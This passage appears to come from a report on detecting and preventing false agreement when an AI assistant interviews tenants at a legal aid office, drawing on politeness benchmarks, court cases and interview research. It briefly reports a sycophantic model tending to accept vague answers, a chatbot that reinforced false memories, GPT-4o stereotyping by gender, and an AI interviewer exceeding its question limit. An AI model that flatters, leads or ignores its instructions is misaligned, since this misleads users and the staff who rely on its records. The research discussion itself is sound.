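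These percentages are invented, and multiplying them works only if the signals are independent. Short answers tend to be fast, for example, so counting brevity and speed as separate evidence would make false agreement seem more likely than it is. A classifier trained on enough real examples could learn how strongly each combination of signals indicates false agreement.

A detector of false agreement would need examples in which researchers knew what the speaker actually believed. Labels from people who had only read the transcripts would not be enough. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested an AI judge of politeness on 135 pieces of feedback about things like recitals and presentations. The judge identified all 31 of the blunt remarks but only one of the 14 that expressed criticism indirectly. It saw only the remarks, whereas the people who labeled the data also knew each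 speaker's private rating, so they could recognize "It was interesting" as criticism when the rating was zero out of three. Similarly, someone who sees only a "yes" in a transcript may not be able to tell whether the speaker meant it.

Researchers could get better labels by giving volunteers a letter, having them privately write down its date, and then having an assistant suggest either that date or a different one. They would then know which yeses contradicted what the person had written. They would also need plenty of correct suggestions to measure how often the detector flagged sincere answers. However, volunteers have less reason to defer to the assistant than a tenant who needs a lawyer.

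Real interviews would supply that pressure, but their labels would be less certain. A second interviewer could later ask open questions and look at the notice. If the date differed from the file, the tenant might have agreed falsely or remembered wrongly. Researchers could also play her the recording and ask what she had meant, as Mirrawana explained his answers in his affidavit. People may forget or be embarrassed, though, so using several of these methods would be better than using one. The final test should involve people whose conversations the developers had not used for training, and report error rates separately for each language.

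### A detector for hidden disagreement

Earlier software had trouble with the much simpler task of recognizing when its users had agreed on an answer. The main fault of the system described in *Detecting Agreement in Multi-party Conversational AI* (2023) was reporting agreement that had not happened. Its accuracy was 80 percent after the researchers excluded errors caused by a microphone problem, but they ran only six evaluations.

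Liu and colleagues made the closest recent attempt to detect false agreement. They generated conversations between two simulated coworkers who appeared to agree but had different goals or assumptions that neither mentioned. In one test, a model read the conversation and listed the hidden disagreements. In another, it wrote multiple-choice questions, which the simulated coworkers answered separately. Different answers indicated a possible disagreement, without the model having to decide whether there was one.

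Asking questions worked better for all nine models. GPT-5.4's F1 score rose from 32.2 to 49.5 percent, the highest of the nine. F1 combines the share of questions that exposed a planted disagreement with the share of planted disagreements the model found. When Liu et al. also gave GPT-5.4 the colleagues' private goals and assumptions, it scored 82.0 percent. This suggests that the main difficulty was missing information, which a newer model reading the same transcript would also lack.

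They then trained a small model to write such questions, and it scored 51.8 percent, not clearly different from GPT-5.4. They tried both models on transcripts of 18 real meetings with 43 participants. The small model found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed were real and had gone unspoken, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. So the method can work with real people, though nobody knows how many disagreements both models missed.

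All of these people were agreeing with one another, not with an AI system. An intake assistant could adapt the idea by asking the tenant a multiple-choice question and comparing her answer with its own record. If the record shows that she received court papers, the assistant could ask which document she has and give her four options: a letter from the landlord, papers from a court, both, or "I don't know". If she chose the letter, her answer would contradict the record, and she and the assistant could sort out the discrepancy.

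Liu and colleagues warn against using their detector to judge people for jobs or pay, or to let one side monitor the other without equal access to the results. The second warning matters for intake because the office would normally see the detector's output and the tenant wouldn't. She should at least be able to see which answers the system has flagged and correct them.

### Can models recognize ritual politeness?

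Detecting false agreement also requires knowing when people don't expect to be taken literally. In *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness, people often refuse things they would like and make offers they expect others to decline. An Iranian taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time," but the passenger should insist on paying.

In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could handle taarof. Their benchmark, TaarofBench, has 450 role-play scenarios. Good manners call for taarof in about 70 percent of them, and a direct reply is better in the rest. Five models played a role in each scenario, and GPT-4 graded their replies against the expected behavior. Groups of 11 people also answered a sample of 30 scenarios.

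| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models' scores seem to understate their ability with taarof. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent. But polite replies were often wrong for the situation. A standard classifier rated about 84 percent of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, while only about 42 percent were right.

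TaarofBench is an imperfect test for an AI interviewer. Only about a quarter of the scenarios required a model to recognize a ritual phrase and respond to it, which is the skill an intake assistant needs. The others tested whether the model could begin or continue the ritual. The models tested also date from 2024.

Newer models do much better on a related test. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenes from a Chinese palace drama in which characters insult one another with kind words. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash were both 89.6 percent accurate at telling sincere politeness from mock politeness and open rudeness, compared with 59.4 percent for GPT-5. But no model scored above 58.4 percent at predicting how each listener would react. Some models may also have relied on knowledge of the drama, since Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy on a set of questions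 fell from 67.9 to 58.2 percent when the researchers changed the characters' names.

These results may not carry over to intake, because mock politeness conceals hostility, while a deferential "yes" conceals doubt or confusion. Kang and colleagues also found that adding a textbook definition of mock politeness to the instructions lowered the accuracy of all three models they tested this on. Developers adding a definition of gratuitous concurrence to an assistant's instructions should test whether it helps.

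*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found errors closer to the tenant's case. It tested five openly available models on Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. When a Hindi speaker answered an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("Let's see, I'll try"), the models predicted that she would come, but native speakers recognize a polite refusal. Models also made the opposite mistake. In a Malayalam example, a young relative at a wedding accepted some cash while saying it wasn't necessary, and models took this as a real refusal. If an assistant asked a tenant to send her notice by Friday and she said, "I'll try," it could easily record a promise she had not made.

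The order of an answer can also cause errors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that an AI judge overlooked AI models' refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of a response. The models often explained themselves before refusing. An AI judge might similarly overlook a tenant's disagreement if it came after a long explanation.

A model used to detect false agreement may itself tend to agree. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven small models on pairs of statements about Persian customs, one following the custom and the other breaking it. Some models accepted both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. The most extreme, Qwen2-7B, accepted 84 percent of the statements that followed custom but rejected only 19 percent of those that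 broke it.

Extra training in Persian didn't solve this problem. A Persian version of Llama 3.1 rejected 30 percent of violations, while the original rejected 73 percent. Larger models may do better, but developers should still test any detector on sincere and false yeses separately. If most yeses were sincere, a detector that labeled every "yes" sincere would look accurate while missing all the false ones.

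### What should happen after a flag?

Suppose an office collects 1,000 yes answers, of which 100 are false. Its detector catches 70 percent of the false answers and wrongly flags 20 percent of the sincere ones. It will flag 70 false answers and 180 sincere ones, so 70 of its 250 flags, or 28 percent, will be right. Among the 750 answers it does not flag, 30 will be false.

The result depends heavily on how common false agreement is. The same detector would perform like this in three offices:

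| False yeses per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 196 | 7% |
| 100 | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| 300 | 210 | 140 | 60% |

An office needs to estimate how often its callers give false yeses before it can interpret a flag on one answer. Without that estimate, staff could easily assume that if a detector catches 70 percent of false yeses, 70 percent of the answers it flags are false.

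With 100 false yeses, an office that disbelieved every flagged answer would wrongly doubt 180 sincere ones. When an answer is flagged, the assistant should instead ask a better question, such as "What date is on the letter?" This takes a tenant who was right only a few seconds to answer, and it gives one who was going along a chance to say something different. Repeating "So it was March, right?" would not help, because the tenant could simply agree again.

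Extra questions also make interviews longer. If each interview contains 20 yeses, the 1,000 answers come from 50 people, who will each face five more questions on average. The assistant should save these questions for facts that could change the outcome, such as a deadline. It should still ask open questions about the most important facts when no flag appears, because 30 false yeses go unflagged.

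### Should the user's cultural group count?

A detector's flags could be more accurate if it accounted for how common gratuitous concurrence is in a person's community. In the arithmetic above, a flag that is right 28 percent of the time would be right 60 percent of the time for a group in which three in ten yeses were false. But the calculation needs a reliable rate for the group and a reliable way to decide who belongs to it. No such rate seems to exist for Aboriginal people answering an AI system, and Australian courts have struggled to decide who belongs to the group.

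*R v Aubrey*, a 1995 Queensland appeal, concerned a 16-year-old from the Aboriginal community of Cherbourg who had been convicted of manslaughter after he punched a man outside a hotel and the man died. Police had questioned him without a lawyer or legal officer, although a police directive required one for "persons under disability". According to the directive, this category would include many Aboriginal people. Officers were not to rely on skin color or ancestry, but to consider education, knowledge of English and "gross cultural differences".

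The judges used different tests. The trial judge thought the rules were particularly meant for "tribal people withdrawn from the European way of living". On appeal, the majority asked whether this boy was at a disadvantage and decided he was not. One of them, Justice Davies, found that he had no difficulty with English, partly because he had given police some long, descriptive answers. Fitzgerald, the court's president, dissented and called the trial judge's view too narrow. He held that the boy's Aboriginality and life experience had put him at a disadvantage, and that his confession should not have been admitted.

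Eades criticizes both the "tribal" test and the reliance on fluency. She thinks the boy's grammar was probably close to general Australian English, but that he probably still used silence and agreement in Aboriginal ways, which a judge reading a transcript could miss. Her criticism of the tests is convincing, but she doesn't analyze his police interview in detail, so it doesn't follow that he agreed falsely. His long answers are evidence that he could describe events in English, but they can't show whether he meant a bare "yes" elsewhere.

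Nine years later, the problem came up in *Stack v Western Australia* with a prosecution witness, an 18-year-old Aboriginal man from Perth. The trial judge had warned the jury about Aboriginal ways of using English and stopped the defense from asking the witness leading questions. The appeal judges noted that the witness lived in a suburb, had attended high school until midway through year 10, had studied art and photography, and spoke no Aboriginal language. One judge wrote that nothing in this background suggested gratuitous concurrence. The court allowed the appeal by two to one because the trial judge should not have stopped the leading questions.

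Eades replies that a person can have this background and still have spent most of his social life among Aboriginal people. A caller's social circle would be a better guide than their address, but an intake assistant couldn't learn about it without a long, intrusive interview. Two of the judges also noted that the witness had disagreed with counsel, sometimes "vigorously". Such disagreement is at least evidence from the conversation itself, though Mirrawana's corrections show that it isn't conclusive.

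The *Stack* case also shows that protecting one person can disadvantage another, since the ban on leading questions limited how the accused man's lawyer could test the evidence against him. An intake office rarely faces this conflict, because it can ask everyone an open question about the notice without disadvantaging the landlord.

A group label can also encourage stereotypes. In the 2006 murder trial in New South Wales, defense counsel reasonably objected that jury directions on Aboriginal English would introduce "a whole range of assumptions which may or may not be appropriate". Eades and the judge Dean Mildren developed directions of this kind. To limit the danger, the directions use the words "many", "often" and "may", and leave the jury to decide what to believe. Software that turned the same advice into a higher suspicion score for every Aboriginal caller would lose those qualifications.

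Models have already misused group labels in this way. Gohari Sadr and colleagues changed only the gender of the people in some taarof scenarios, where the expected behavior was the same for men and women. When a female co-worker offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, saying that sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders". The expected behavior was a polite refusal, so a grader could mark the reply as correct despite the stereotype. The researchers recommend letting users control any cultural adaptation instead of having the model guess who they are.

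Relying on behavior avoids some of these problems but can still be unfair. Suppose half of the 900 sincere yeses in the earlier example come from people using a second language. If they pause more and give shorter answers, the detector might wrongly flag 30 percent of their yeses and 10 percent of everyone else's. Of the 180 wrong flags, 135 would fall on second-language speakers, even though the software never used a group label. To check for this, the office would need to compare error rates between groups in a separate study, with the participants' consent.

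Knowledge about groups is therefore most useful when an office designs its interview. Fluent speakers of Aboriginal English may agree out of courtesy, and "I'll try" can mean no in Hindi. An office that knows this can give every caller more time, ask fewer leading questions, and offer an interpreter or a human interviewer. *PragAlign* (2026), a system that helps people write replies in Chinese and Japanese, takes a similar approach. It asks a clarifying question when missing information could change the reply, and does not infer the right reply from a cultural label.

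To judge whether a particular answer is false agreement, the office should rely on what happened in the conversation rather than on the caller's background. From the note "Said yes to a leading question, date not confirmed", the lawyer can see what to ask next. A note such as "Aboriginal caller, may be agreeing" would encourage her to doubt everything else the tenant had said.

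## Which ways of asking prevent it?

The tenant's file contains a doubtful "yes" because the assistant suggested March. If it had asked when the notice came, she might still have got the month wrong, but she would have had no suggestion to agree with. Several methods of preventing false agreement rely on not suggesting an answer, and most of the evidence for them comes from interviews conducted by people.

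### Asking without naming an answer

*Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared directive and non-directive probes in a test of a draft health questionnaire. In this kind of test, interviewers ask people how they understood each question so that researchers can fix confusing wording. One draft question asked how important it was to judge people by their own actions and not their relatives'. The directive probe was "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" and the non-directive probe was "who were you picturing doing the judging?"

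The researchers deliberately wrote directive probes that named unlikely readings. They randomly assigned each person to directive or non-directive probes and analyzed 67 interviews, 41 with directive probes and 26 with non-directive ones.

| How people responded | Directive probes | Non-directive probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the unlikely reading as their only one | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave it together with another reading | 6.6% | 13.2% |
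| Gave a different reading | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| Only said "no" | 41.6% | Not applicable |

According to the paper's abstract, people affirmed the suggested readings over five times as often as others volunteered them. In the detailed results, they did so about four times as often if we count only volunteers who gave that reading alone, and twice as often if we include those who also gave another. The fivefold difference is in how often people offered a different reading, so the abstract seems to have swapped the two results.

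These figures allow a rough estimate of how often people agree with something untrue. Assume that about 23 percent of people in both groups really held the unlikely reading, and that those who did always said so when given a directive probe. The other 22 percentage points of agreement then came from the 77 percent who didn't hold it, which gives them a 29 percent chance of a false "yes". At this rate, in the earlier calculation about the tenant's notice, the probability that March is right after a "yes" would be 0.59. The estimate may be too high, because people who got the open probe may not have mentioned every reading they had. It also concerns how people understood a question, which they may find harder to check than the date of a letter.

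With directive probes, people without a bachelor's degree accepted the suggested reading 53 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for graduates. With non-directive probes, the figures were 21 and 26 percent. Non-directive probes therefore reduced agreement most among people without a degree, and interviewers could use them without knowing anyone's education. Latino respondents did not agree more than non-Latino whites, but only ten of the 67 respondents were non-Latino white.

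Open probes take more effort to answer, and about 3 percent of the replies to them made no sense or didn't address the question. Interviewers therefore had a list of possible answers to read out if someone was stuck. Conrad and colleagues also accept a directive question when it checks something the person has already said or implied. If the tenant said "around Easter," the interviewer can ask whether she meant before or after Easter Sunday, but not "You got the notice in March, right?", which suggests a month she never mentioned.

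### A chatbot that took first accounts

An interviewer can also let people describe events before asking about details. Police in England and Wales have a protocol for taking a brief account from witnesses soon after a crime. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam tested whether a chatbot could take these accounts when no officer was available.

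Ninety adults watched a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them answered a fixed set of questions from an interviewer, and another third typed answers to a similar set from a chatbot called ChatCharlie. The rest gave no account. A week later, the same interviewer questioned everyone in person, asking first for a free account and then about details. Coders checked the answers against 111 details from the video.

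| First account | Correct details a week later | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the chatbot | 56.7 | 6.6 | 88.9% |
| To an interviewer | 52.5 | 4.4 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 85.2% |

People who had used the chatbot recalled almost 50% more details than those who had given no account, and did about as well as those who had talked to a person. However, they made more errors than those who had talked to a person when answering the later questions about details. The paper is inconsistent about invented details. Its text reports fewer of them in both groups that gave a first account, but its table shows the lowest average for the group that gave no account.

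The benefit probably came from recalling the robbery early, since a human interviewer produced it too. ChatCharlie only collected answers to set questions, unlike the police chatbot that reinforced false memories. Dando and Adam's results suggest that a chatbot can question witnesses without reinforcing false memories. But their experiment included no leading questions, so it can't show whether people would have falsely agreed with ChatCharlie. A language model that writes its own follow-up questions could also behave differently from this scripted prototype.

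People's confidence did not predict their accuracy. They rated their whole account rather than each answer, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that asking "Are you sure?" would reveal which of the tenant's answers to trust.

A free account may be long and still omit the date the lawyer needs. Taking one by telephone also requires software that can wait through pauses. Some people, like Robyn Kina, won't tell a stranger the most important part, however open the questions are.

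### Explaining a question without answering it

Making a question more open may not help a person who has not understood it. Survey interviewers traditionally avoid explaining questions, in case different explanations lead to different answers. *Quantitative conversations* gives an example of what they say instead: "please answer according to your understanding of this term". That reply would be useless to a tenant who doesn't know which of her letters is "the notice".

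Davis, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *An ounce of prevention*, tested more flexible interviewing in a telephone survey of 891 Latino respondents. Of these, 596 had standard interviews and 295 had interviewers who could explain the questions. In each group, about half used agree/disagree scales, and the rest used scales that didn't ask about agreement.

Flexible interviewing reduced acquiescence, but dropping the agree/disagree scales made no difference. Recordings of some interviews suggested that the flexible approach worked because interviewers explained questions even when nobody seemed confused, and helped people match their answers to the available options. Unprompted explanations matter for people who say "yes" out of politeness, since they may never admit they are confused.

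A clarification explains what the question means, while a suggestion makes one answer more likely than another. "By 'notice' I mean a letter telling you to pay or move out by a certain date" is a clarification. "That's probably the letter you got in March" is a suggestion. One way to tell them apart is to imagine one tenant whose notice came in March and another whose notice came in April. The clarification helps both answer correctly, but the suggestion pushes the April tenant toward a mistake.

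Conrad and Schober (2000) argue that interviewers should clarify questions because the same words can mean different things to different people. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) report in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* that clarifying a question makes answers more accurate. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people were asked about fictional situations, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Conrad and Schober describe three of these and a field experiment in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*. They also acknowledge a drawback, which is that interviewers no longer all behave in the same way.

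An AI system could explain a term differently to every caller, or reveal its guess about the answer in the explanation. The office could avoid this by having its lawyers write the definitions in each language and letting the assistant choose only when to use them. Helping people match their answers to a list needs more care, because the assistant could choose for them, as the telephone system did when it turned "liberal" into "somewhat liberal".

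### Choices and "I don't know"

Removing the agree/disagree scales made no difference in the telephone survey, although *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* reviews studies that found better measurement when people rated the subject itself. For example, they would rate their health as "good" or "bad" instead of agreeing that it was good. Both findings can be true because measurement quality depends on more than acquiescence. An agreeable person can still choose the positive end of a scale that runs from "not important" to "extremely important" every time.

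For many of the tenant's facts, such as whether something happened in March or April, no answer is more agreeable than another. Asking her to pick a month could therefore reduce false agreement even if changing an opinion scale doesn't. None of these studies tested this.

Asking about the person directly may also help. Researchers developing the *Agency in Contraceptive Decisions Scale* in Uganda and Nigeria first read people statements such as "I believe the government should provide methods to avoid pregnancy for free." People often responded in general terms rather than about themselves. Their answers reflected their own views better when the researchers reworded the statements as questions beginning "Do you believe...?" These yes/no questions could still draw a false "yes".

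Lists of choices can be hard to remember over the telephone. In *Fielding the research participant perception survey*, which included phone interviews with Latino immigrants, many people forgot the question or the options and the interviewer had to repeat them. Yes/no questions needed less repetition. Either/or questions can also fail, as when Aboriginal witnesses answered them with "yes". An assistant that gets a "yes" to "March or April?" should go back to an open question instead of picking a month.

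The options should include "I don't know", and the assistant should say at the start that this is a useful answer. Some people will choose it to save effort, so the office will get fewer dates. Suppose 70 of 100 tenants remember the month. If the other 30 have to guess and a third guess correctly, the office gets 80 correct dates and 20 wrong ones. Suppose instead that it offers "I don't know", and 24 of those 30 choose it, along with six who do remember. If a third of the remaining guesses are correct, the office gets 66 correct dates, four wrong ones and 30 blanks.

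The office has lost 14 correct dates and avoided 16 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what staff do about the blanks. They can ask to see the letter when a date is blank, but they have no reason to check a wrong date in a record that looks complete.

### Asking people to explain it back

Teach-back can show whether someone has understood what the system told them, but it can't show when the tenant's letter came, because only she has that information. In an intake interview, it is therefore best suited to explanations and permissions, such as who will see her file.

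The method is common in medicine. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues studied 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department (*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, 2020). The first 239 had the usual conversation with a doctor. The next 244 had the same conversation, and then a nurse asked them to restate their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to return. The nurse repeated in different words anything they couldn't recall.

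A researcher tested each patient right after the conversation and again by telephone two to four days later. In the first test, 49 percent of the group without teach-back had failed to fully understand or remember something, compared with 11.9 percent of the teach-back group. In the telephone test, the figures were 53.1 and 34.1 percent. Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a conversation of just over three minutes.

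The patients in the teach-back group had just practiced the answers, which probably explains some of the immediate benefit. The study also didn't assign patients at random, and it excluded people who spoke too little Dutch, though they might have needed the check most.

Reviews of other research are favorable but cautious. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, found benefits in 95 percent of the studies it covered, though most measured learning immediately afterward. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was that parents gave children the right dose of medicine more often. But the trials often combined teach-back with other help, such as pictures or dosing syringes, so it is hard to tell how much teach-back contributed. Şenol and colleagues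 also describe an analysis of randomized trials in which teach-back's effect on knowledge varied.

There is much less research on using teach-back remotely. *Teach Back Techniques in Telehealth* found only ten suitable studies of virtual care. An AI system would also have to judge whether the tenant's version was right, and a sycophantic model might accept a vague one.

Being tested can be embarrassing. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends a "framing statement" that focuses on how well both sides are communicating. The assistant could say, "I want to check that I explained this clearly," before asking the tenant to describe what will happen next.

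### Acknowledging answers without praising them

Standard survey practice is to keep feedback as neutral as possible. When a tenant gives March as her answer, replying "Thank you, I've noted that" tells her that the assistant has heard her. Replying "Great, that's really helpful" may also suggest that March was the expected answer. The assistant should acknowledge "I don't know" and corrections in the same way as any other answer, or she will notice which answers get a warmer response.

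*Quantitative conversations* raises the concern that strictly scripted interviews can make it harder to build rapport. This matters for a legal aid office, where clients may be frightened or upset. The assistant can respond to distress ("I'm sorry, that sounds very hard") without suggesting that a date is correct. Dando and Adam warn that interviewers can unintentionally encourage witnesses too much. Their chatbot made no attempt at rapport and did as well as a person in the first interview.

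In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, respondents rated a system instructed to stay neutral above the midpoint for politeness, clarity, motivation, impartiality and compassion, though compassion scored lower than the rest. However, *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, leaves the effect of affirmation on respondents to future research. Until that research is done, the false memory experiment is reason enough to avoid praising the facts people give.

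### What longer interviews cost

The best evidence on length comes from the experiment with 2,243 US adults. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, asked people about immigration and tariffs in December 2024. They randomly divided them into five groups:

- rating scales only
- rating scales, then a fixed question asking why they held that view
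- rating scales, then an AI interview
- an AI interview, then rating scales
- an AI interview only

The AI's instructions were to ask up to three follow-up questions on each subject and to avoid leading questions. It sometimes exceeded the limit, so developers need to read transcripts to check that the AI follows their instructions.

The AI interviews produced more than twice as many words as the fixed question, and more reasons. The longest version took about 14 minutes, compared with six or seven for the rating scales alone, but satisfaction fell only slightly, if at all. Of the 2,253 people who started the survey, only ten failed to finish, and all ten left before reaching the AI interview. This is encouraging, but the participants were experienced survey takers earning $3. A tenant on her lunch break has less time, though she also has a stronger reason to finish.

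Other researchers found small drawbacks. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* reports that the chatbot's extra questions made the experience slightly worse. The same NORC team had limited the chatbot to one probe per question because too many can make people stop answering. Leybzon and colleagues had human interviewers call back people who had taken the AI telephone survey. Those who had completed the shorter version rated it more highly, but only 24 people took part in that round of calls.

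The AI interviews may also have changed people's opinions. When people explained their views to the AI after using the rating scale, their later ratings moved very slightly toward the extremes, by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, on a measure from −3 to 3. The fixed "why" question produced shifts of 0.057 and 0.024, which could have been due to chance. The shifts may therefore depend more on people explaining their views than on whether an AI asks them to.

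A larger difference appeared when the AI interview came first. People then rated their support for letting undocumented immigrants stay legally 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale, but there was no such difference for tariffs. Austin and colleagues studied opinions, so their results don't show that open questions change memories of dates. Still, an intake assistant rarely needs to ask tenants to defend an answer, and asking "What does the letter say?" is more useful than asking "Why do you think it came in March?"

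### The tenant's interview, rewritten

With these methods, the tenant's interview could go like this:

1. The assistant explains that it is an automated system, that she can ask for a person at any time, and that "I don't know" is a useful answer. It then asks what has been happening with her home. She says that the landlord has wanted her out "since around Easter".
2. The assistant thanks her and asks what letters she has received. She mentions one about repairs, one about rent and one taped to her door.
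3. It explains that it is looking for a letter telling her to pay or move out by a certain date, and asks which of them, if any, does that. She says it is the one from the door. The assistant doesn't mention how these letters usually arrive, because that could have pointed her to one of the three.
4. It asks what date is on the letter, if she has it there, and waits while she looks. She reads out April 2. It then asks what day she received it, and she says, "Around Easter, maybe."
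5. It asks what, if anything, she has received from a court. She says, "Nothing."
6. It reads out the address the office has from an earlier call and asks whether she still lives there. She says "yes". A confirmation question is reasonable here because the address came from her and she is likely to notice a mistake.
7. It explains that a volunteer lawyer will see her answers. To check that it has been clear, it asks her to say in her own words who will see them. She says, "The judge?" The assistant explains again in simpler words and asks her once more.
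8. It reads back the main facts and asks what it should change or add. She says that it all sounds fine.

March never comes up, and it would have been wrong. The teach-back question also reveals a misunderstanding that "Is that okay?" would probably not have revealed.

The file should keep her words and show where each fact came from:

| Fact | What the tenant said | How the file labels it |
|---|---|---|
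| The letter is dated April 2 | "April 2" | Volunteered, reading from the letter |
| She received it on an unknown date | "Around Easter, maybe" | Volunteered, unsure |
| She has no court papers | "Nothing" | Volunteered, in reply to an open question |
| Her address is unchanged | "Yes" | Confirmed only, address from an earlier call |

Her general approval of the summary should go in a separate note. It shouldn't turn "unsure" into "confirmed" or count as a second source for the date.

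Conrad and colleagues used similar labels to separate answers that people volunteered from those they only affirmed. Two people coded each transcript independently, and their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so human reviewers can apply the distinction consistently. Software could record most of these labels automatically, since it has a copy of every question it asked.

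This interview is several times longer than the original, which is another reason to save the full method for facts that could change the outcome.

### When should a person or an interpreter take over?

In the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Communicating Rights to Non-Native Speakers of English* (2015), Diana Eades summarizes recommendations for police by 21 linguists, psychologists, lawyers and interpreters. Under these, as under the Anunga rules, police should have suspects explain their rights in their own words. If a suspect only repeats the officer's words or stays silent, police should stop the interview until a professional interpreter arrives, even if the suspect has already declined one.

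An intake assistant could adapt this rule by offering an interpreter if the tenant can't restate an important point after a second, simpler explanation, or keeps giving echo answers to open questions. It should make the offer in her preferred language and not ask, "Do you speak English?", because a polite "yes" would leave her without an interpreter. It should also consider whether she can hear it properly, since an interpreter won't fix a bad connection or hearing loss.

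A staff member should take over in these cases:

- The tenant asks for a person, even indirectly.
- Two of her answers about a deadline conflict, and the letter doesn't settle the matter.
- She is in danger or too distressed to continue.
- She seems unwilling to discuss something with a machine, or unsure whether she is allowed to.

People who agree out of courtesy may not ask to speak to a person, so the office could have a staff member check the key facts in every urgent case. The staff member should see the tenant's exact words and the labels, and begin with an open question. If they begin with "So the letter is dated April 2, right?", the tenant could falsely agree with them too.

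When nobody is available, the assistant should leave uncertain facts blank and tell the tenant when someone will call. It should mark the file as urgent if she may have received an eviction notice, because the deadline may already be running.
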